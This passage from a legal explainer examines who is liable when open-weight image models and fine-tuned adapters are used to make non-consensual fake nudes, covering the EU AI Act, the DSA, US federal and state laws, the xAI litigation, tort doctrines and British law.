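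Article 5 applies to systems, not models, so if Alder's weights are only a model, it does not apply to them whatever the licence. The lack of an open-source exemption therefore matters only for open systems, though some commentators cite it as if it also settled whether Article 5 covers open weights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a modifier can come under those too. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if

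C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

where C is the amount of computing used for training. Suppose Alder trained its model for 150,000 processor-hours. The hobbyist would cross the threshold only by using more than 50,000 hours on the same hardware. An adapter may need just a few, so almost nobody who posts one will be a model provider under this rule.

Crossing the threshold would change little for Maya anyway. The modifier would have to document the changes, summarize the added training data and have a copyright policy for that data. None of these duties requires the modifier to prevent nude images. Much heavier duties apply to anyone who modifies a model the law classes as a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

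Article 5 has no computing threshold. The operator of a nudify app may train nothing, but becomes the provider of a system by adding a website and a payment page to somebody else's fine-tune. Köver says the new rules treat a deliberately modified open model, such as one stripped of its safeguards, as a separate development for which the modifier is liable. This is fair to releasers. The business that offers dog portraits could also be the provider of its own modified system, but it would break the ban only if nude images were a foreseeable outcome and it had no adequate safeguards.

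The hobbyist's position is less certain. Alexandersson states that anyone who makes an adapter for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system and isn't allowed to share it in the EU, but he also writes that the ban doesn't obviously cover the distribution of weights. An adapter needs a base model to run, so it's even further from being a system than Alder's weights are. But a court might consider the adapter and base model together, since the hobbyist designed the adapter for that particular model and intended people to run them together.

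The hobbyist might also argue that no market is involved. Supplying a system counts as making it available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", though the system itself can be free. Selling access to adapters or collecting bounties for them is probably a commercial activity, but posting one adapter for fun may not be. A provider can also break the ban by "putting into service" a system, which means supplying it directly to a deployer or using it oneself for its intended purpose. Private downloaders are not deployers, so supplying a system to them does not count. These definitions come from product law and fit poorly with a community in which unpaid strangers supply one another.

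### What hubs must do under the Digital Services Act

A hub that hosts other people's files usually isn't their provider. At most it resembles a distributor, which the Act defines as a company, other than the provider or importer, that makes a system available in the EU. Article 5 prohibits placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but doesn't mention later distribution. The Act also doesn't change the liability rules for hosts in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

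Under the DSA, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that its users upload if it doesn't know about the material. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it. It must also give people a way to report such material, but the law can't impose a general duty to search everything the host stores. If a researcher sends Hugging Face a link to a prohibited undressing program, the company can't leave the program online and still rely on its protection as a host.

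This works only if the file is illegal. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* explains that where national law already prohibits sexualized images made without consent, online services of every size have to act against them. When it was written, such deepfakes were not yet a separate offence in Germany, though the justice ministry was drafting a law. But a ban on the images doesn't automatically make it illegal to host an adapter that can generate them. If an adapter isn't an AI system, or if its maker had no commercial activity, the hub may have no duty under Article 5 and the DSA to delete it.

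Hubs that run demos face a greater legal risk. In the audit of Hugging Face that Stan covered, most of the image editors tested complied with a plain request to undress a woman, so that outcome is clearly foreseeable and reproducible. Each demo's author is probably the provider, having built the system and published it under their own name. The hub would be a provider if it offered such a demo as its own product. As a deployer, it would breach the ban only if it ran the demo to make prohibited images, which would be hard to show for a general image editor. Even so, a company whose processors generate the picture has a weaker claim to be a mere host than one that stores a file, and a court might not give it the same protection.

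The DSA places additional duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudify apps, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. This choice of services makes sense for reducing casual use, since many people find the apps through stores and searches, but none of them is a model hub, so the requests put no direct pressure on the sites that supply the models.

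### Who enforces the ban, and what a violation can cost

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For most large companies the higher figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky points out, the lower figure applies, so an app operator with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000. The lower cap protects a small lab from ruin over an honest mistake, but a profitable nudify business could pay the fine and keep operating, so authorities would also have to shut the service down.

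The European Commission and national authorities share enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. It would probably handle Alder's own demo, if Alder's model counts as general-purpose. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities handle most other cases, including a nudify app whose operator built it on Alder's model. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act, according to Köver.

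National authorities, which have the least reach, will often be responsible for the most harmful businesses. The operators of these businesses may be anonymous, based outside the EU and able to move to a new web address within days. The AI Office supervises companies that are easier to act against because they have known offices and something to lose. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system under its exclusive supervision, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

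Individuals such as Maya can file a complaint with the competent authority or, according to the European Commission, enforce the ban directly in court. To act against the tool's supplier, she would first have to find out which app Daniel used and who runs it.

An authority can also require a system to be withdrawn from the market, which for an open model would mean removing the official download. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling systems that deployers already have, which is impossible for downloaded weights.

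### Criticism from both sides

AlgorithmWatch fears, Köver reports, that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. The final text of the ban addresses much of this concern. Providers need only reasonable safeguards, and the foreseeability test excludes significant modification by somebody else. However, developers must also respond when people find a way around the safeguards, so even careful ones are not completely immune.

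Alexandersson expects companies to block too much rather than risk an enormous fine, and warns that governments could later use the same controls against other content. Overblocking is plausible because a provider that can't tell an adult's own photo from a stolen one may refuse both, along with medical or artistic nudes. Lawmakers anticipated this problem and excluded those uses from the ban where the person consents or no identifiable person appears, but the exclusion doesn't oblige companies to allow them. Alexandersson also objects more broadly that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people may distribute. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent providers from developing such technical capabilities, but this is of little help to a company that wants to release what it has developed.

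The ban may also be too narrow. It could leave out bare weights, unpaid adapter makers and private users, three of the main links between Alder's release and Maya's picture. Criminal law will often cover private users, but people who release bare weights or make adapters without pay may have no equivalent duty elsewhere. Alexandersson also warns that people may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad, which the ban can do little about.

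The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could change, and even the final version won't settle every dispute. When the Commission introduced its 2025 guidance on the Act's older prohibitions, in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, it described that guidance as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. In the meantime, a releaser that wants to be safe should assume that weights packaged with code to run them count as a system, and should publish evidence of what its safeguards can withstand.

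## Who is liable under American and British law?

Like the EU's ban, American and British laws may not apply to Alder, in their case because they mainly target people who make or share fake nudes and businesses that offer to make them. Arkansas has the American law most likely to apply to a company like Alder. At least one American lawsuit now names a releaser, Stability AI, but no court appears to have held a releaser liable for what other people did with a downloaded model.

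### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves alone

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers realistic fakes as well as real photos. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act also requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

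Daniel probably broke this law if he sent Maya's picture to her old colleagues online, though he might argue that a few private messages are not publication. If he had made the picture but kept it to himself, the Act would not apply. A hub that displays users' pictures would have to remove the fake nude of Maya, but not the fine-tune that produced it. Alder has no duty under the Act to filter its data, test its model or add safeguards.

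The removal process also depends on somebody finding the picture. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites this weakness to defend the state's own law in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It adds that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them, which makes criminal penalties hard to enforce.

### Arkansas allows suits against developers

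The Arkansas General Assembly's Act 827, *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), goes further. It criminalizes knowingly creating or distributing a realistic fake nude or sexual image of an identifiable person without their consent, so Daniel would break it even if he showed the picture to nobody.

The Act also allows two kinds of civil suit against the "provider or developer" of the image generator used to make the picture. The state attorney general can sue if a prompt-based generator produced all or most of the picture and the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". The injured person can also sue, and the clause on private suits doesn't mention safeguards. Read literally, that clause would make Alder liable to Maya even if Alder had filtered its data well and the hobbyist had restored the missing ability. A court might resist that reading,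 because under it Alder's precautions would protect it from the state but not from Maya.

The Act doesn't define "developer" or "reasonable safeguards". Alder and the hobbyist each developed part of the technology, and the app operator provided it to Daniel, so all three might be liable. A safety checker that any downloader can leave out might or might not count as a safeguard "in place". The Act exempts telecommunications, information and cable services that carry somebody else's content, but this exemption is in the section on the crime, so it may not apply to civil suits.

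The Arkansas attorney general does not appear to have used the power to sue developers. Two Arkansas families sued xAI in federal court in July 2026, alleging that people had used Grok to make CSAM of their daughters. Potts Law Firm (2026), which announced one of the suits, says the suit raises questions about AI companies' responsibility to implement safeguards. It is unclear whether either family relies on Act 827.

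### Minnesota's ban on offering the function

The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, which means making a realistic picture of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part not shown in the original. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

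*Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a guide from the legislature's nonpartisan research staff, describes violators as companies, but the act itself applies to any "person", which could include the hobbyist.

The ban doesn't apply if nudifying a picture requires technical skill from the user, meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. This exemption protects conventional photo-editing software. It would probably also protect Alder if its model could not draw nudity until someone fine-tuned it. Alder would have a weaker case if the model could undress a person in response to a one-line request, because the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, not in installing the model. Alder could still argue that it doesn't control other people's copies, or that weights alone are not a program.

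The three American laws would probably treat the parties in Maya's case as follows:

| Party | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Arkansas Act 827 | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Liable for publishing the picture | Liable for making or sharing it | Not covered as a user |
| App operator | Not liable just for supplying the tool | Liable as a provider | Liable |
| Hobbyist | Not covered | Possibly liable as a developer | Uncertain |
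| Hub | Must remove reported pictures, not models | Possibly liable as a provider | Uncertain |
| Alder | Not covered | Possibly liable as a developer | Depends on what the released model can do |

### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

xAI sued Minnesota in late July, days before the ban took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech, by banning far more than abusive images. Masnick and Moody, in *Nudification stories*, quote a filing in which the company lists what the law lacks. It doesn't require that the person depicted refused consent, that the provider knew about the misuse or that anyone shared the picture. It also has no protection for providers that police misuse, and no exemption for art, medicine or politics.

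The objection about consent is particularly strong. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator and critic of Musk, pointed out that Grok would break the law by putting her in a bikini even at her own request. In 2020, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an earlier law against sharing intimate images partly because that law required intent and a lack of consent, and exempted protected speech such as journalism. Legislators left those limits out of the new law.

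The state replies that it is regulating a tool, not speech. It cites a 2026 appeals court decision that computer code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, people can still make the same points in other ways: a consenting adult can take a nude photo, and a satirist can use Photoshop. The state also argues that the law doesn't cover parody because it applies only to realistic images, and that laws against sharing pictures come too late because the harm begins when someone makes one.

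The comparison with gun code is imperfect because Minnesota defines the prohibited function by what the pictures show. People can make consensual pictures in other ways, but that does not explain why the state needs to ban this one. The state's argument that existing laws are inadequate is better. It cites xAI's own figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the national clearing house for child exploitation while laws against sharing such images were in force.

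Minnesota says its ban is narrow because xAI can turn off nudification and leave the rest of its image tool working. This argument would not work against Alder, which can't turn off nudification in downloaded copies of its model. If Alder could comply only by withholding the weights, the law would also restrict every lawful use of the model.

No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional. On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Frank also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The US Justice Department had backed xAI in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*,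 2026).

On 2 October, a federal appeals court put Minnesota's nudification law on hold while xAI's lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it reveals little about how the court will rule.

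### Cases against apps, stores and xAI

Most other legal action has also targeted businesses more directly involved with the images than Alder. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in 2024, then turned to the app stores. In July 2026, City Attorney David Chiu sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Chiu argues that the companies aid and abet illegal sales of deepfake pornography by hosting the apps, handling the payments and keeping a share of the money. They had 28 days to explain how they would comply, or the city could seek at least $25,000 per violation.

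Google removed all five apps. Of the eight in its own store, Apple removed three and told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal, which leaves one unexplained. In October, Apple explicitly banned nudify apps disguised as ordinary photo editors, though Sherman notes that its rules already prohibited them. The same legal theory would be harder to use against Alder, which earns nothing from the nudify app and has no account to close. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing services that terrorists used. That case concerned a federal terrorism law, but a releaser would probably rely on similar reasoning.

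xAI has taken both sides of the argument over responsibility. It sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making CSAM with Grok while defending itself against suits that blame the company, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued over sexualized images of real people that users can make with Grok, according to Huo (2026), in *2 states sue Elon Musk's AI company*.

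The lawsuit most relevant to Alder began in March 2026, when three Tennessee teenagers filed a proposed class action against xAI in California. Law360's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok's Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026) reports that their claims rely on CSAM laws and California's unfair competition law. The perpetrator had allegedly used an unnamed app built on xAI's technology, not Grok itself. According to Michigan Public (2026), the plaintiffs said law enforcement had told them of this link, and they accused xAI of licensing its model to app makers to "outsource the liability". A criminal investigation may therefore identify a model that a victim could not trace alone.

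WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that two more plaintiffs joined the suit in July, and that the amended complaint added Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models, as a defendant. The claims are only allegations, and the suit will be a useful precedent for Alder only if the claims against Stability AI concern weights that people downloaded, not a service the company ran. There appears to be no comparable suit over fake nudes of adults against anyone who released such a model.

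### How a negligence claim would run

Even without a special statute, Maya could sue Alder for negligence. She would have to show that Alder owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm for which the law allows damages.

American courts are often reluctant to make a company protect strangers from someone else's crime. Maya would answer that Alder helped create the danger by publishing a model that could draw nudity. She could point to companies that had filtered their data before Alder released its model as evidence that Alder was careless. She would need to prove that Alder should have foreseen this kind of misuse, but not that it foresaw Daniel in particular.

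Causation has a factual part and a legal part. Maya would have to prove that the app used a descendant of Alder's model, and that reasonable precautions would probably have prevented the picture. Alder would reply that the operator could have used another model. If she overcame that, Alder would argue that Daniel's crime broke the legal link between the model's release and her injury. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, rejects this defence when the later crime is the danger that made the defendant's conduct negligent. Fake nudes are such a danger, so Alder's factual defence is probably stronger.

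The injury could be the hardest part of a victim's negligence claim, because many states restrict claims for emotional distress or lost income when nobody suffered physical harm. Megan Hurley, whose photos an acquaintance nudified, told Minnesota legislators that she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt. A court hearing a negligence claim might not compensate those losses. The Minnesota law avoids this problem by expressly allowing damages for mental anguish.

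### Are weights a defective product?

In a product liability case, a court would look more at the model's design than at Alder's conduct. In many states, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. A version trained without sexual images might be such an alternative.

The law developed around physical goods, and courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Software is a closer case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Minnesota cites, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product. But that was a finished consumer app, whereas Alder published a component that others had to build into an app. Giving the model away also makes Alder look less like an ordinary seller, although a company can distribute a free product for commercial reasons.

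Later changes to the model could give Alder another defence. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for an injury caused by such a substantial alteration. A hobbyist who restores filtered-out nudity to Alder's model has made a similar change. The defence is weaker in states where courts consider whether the alteration was foreseeable, and it fails if the model could already undress people in images when Alder released it.

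### Free speech and Section 230

Alder could argue that publishing weights is protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, because people can't learn an author's ideas by reading a billion numbers. The law could also regulate what weights do without targeting any idea they express. But Alder's users also have speech interests, so a court would be warier of a rule that stopped the release than of one that required a modest safeguard.

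Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is a natural defence for a hub that hosts the hobbyist's fine-tune, and Minnesota's ban expressly leaves it intact. It is a weaker defence for Alder, which made the base model itself. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the product's design rather than other people's messages. Maya could argue that her claim also concerns a product's design.

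The law is less settled on whether Section 230 protects a company that runs an image generator. The model generated the nude body from the photo and request Daniel supplied. A company that helps create the unlawful part of a picture has a weak argument that it only carried someone else's information.

### Where British law draws the line

In England and Wales, it is a crime to share a fake intimate image of someone without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such an image of an adult or asking someone else to create one. In January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, the government said it would bring the creation offence into force. These laws target people who create, request or share the images, not the company that trained the model.

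In its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, the British government proposed extending liability for CSAM to the tools used to make it. The bill's original wording made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating such material, with a maximum sentence of five years. That wording would ordinarily exclude a general base model, even one able to produce abuse images, because it was not made for that purpose. It would cover a fine-tune trained to produce them. A fine-tune made for ordinary adult content that someone else misuses would be harder to classify, particularly because the offence also covers tools made to facilitate the creation of abuse images.

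In December 2025, the British government announced a separate ban on nudification tools. A ban limited to tools designed for undressing people would cover Daniel's app but probably not Alder's general model. It might or might not cover the hobbyist's fine-tune, which draws nudity but may not have been designed to depict real people. Unlike the EU's foreseeability test, such a ban could also miss a general photo editor that undresses people on request.

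In November 2025, the government also proposed an amendment to the bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate CSAM, without the testers committing an offence. This would remove the main legal obstacle to testing a model directly. As proposed, the scheme did not require testing, so a careless releaser could choose not to apply.

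A civil claim against Alder in England would face many of the same problems as an American one. English negligence law rarely compensates distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for goods and electricity, so it is a doubtful basis for a claim over downloaded weights. The MP Jess Asato's High Court case has an easier target because it concerns a service that xAI still controls.
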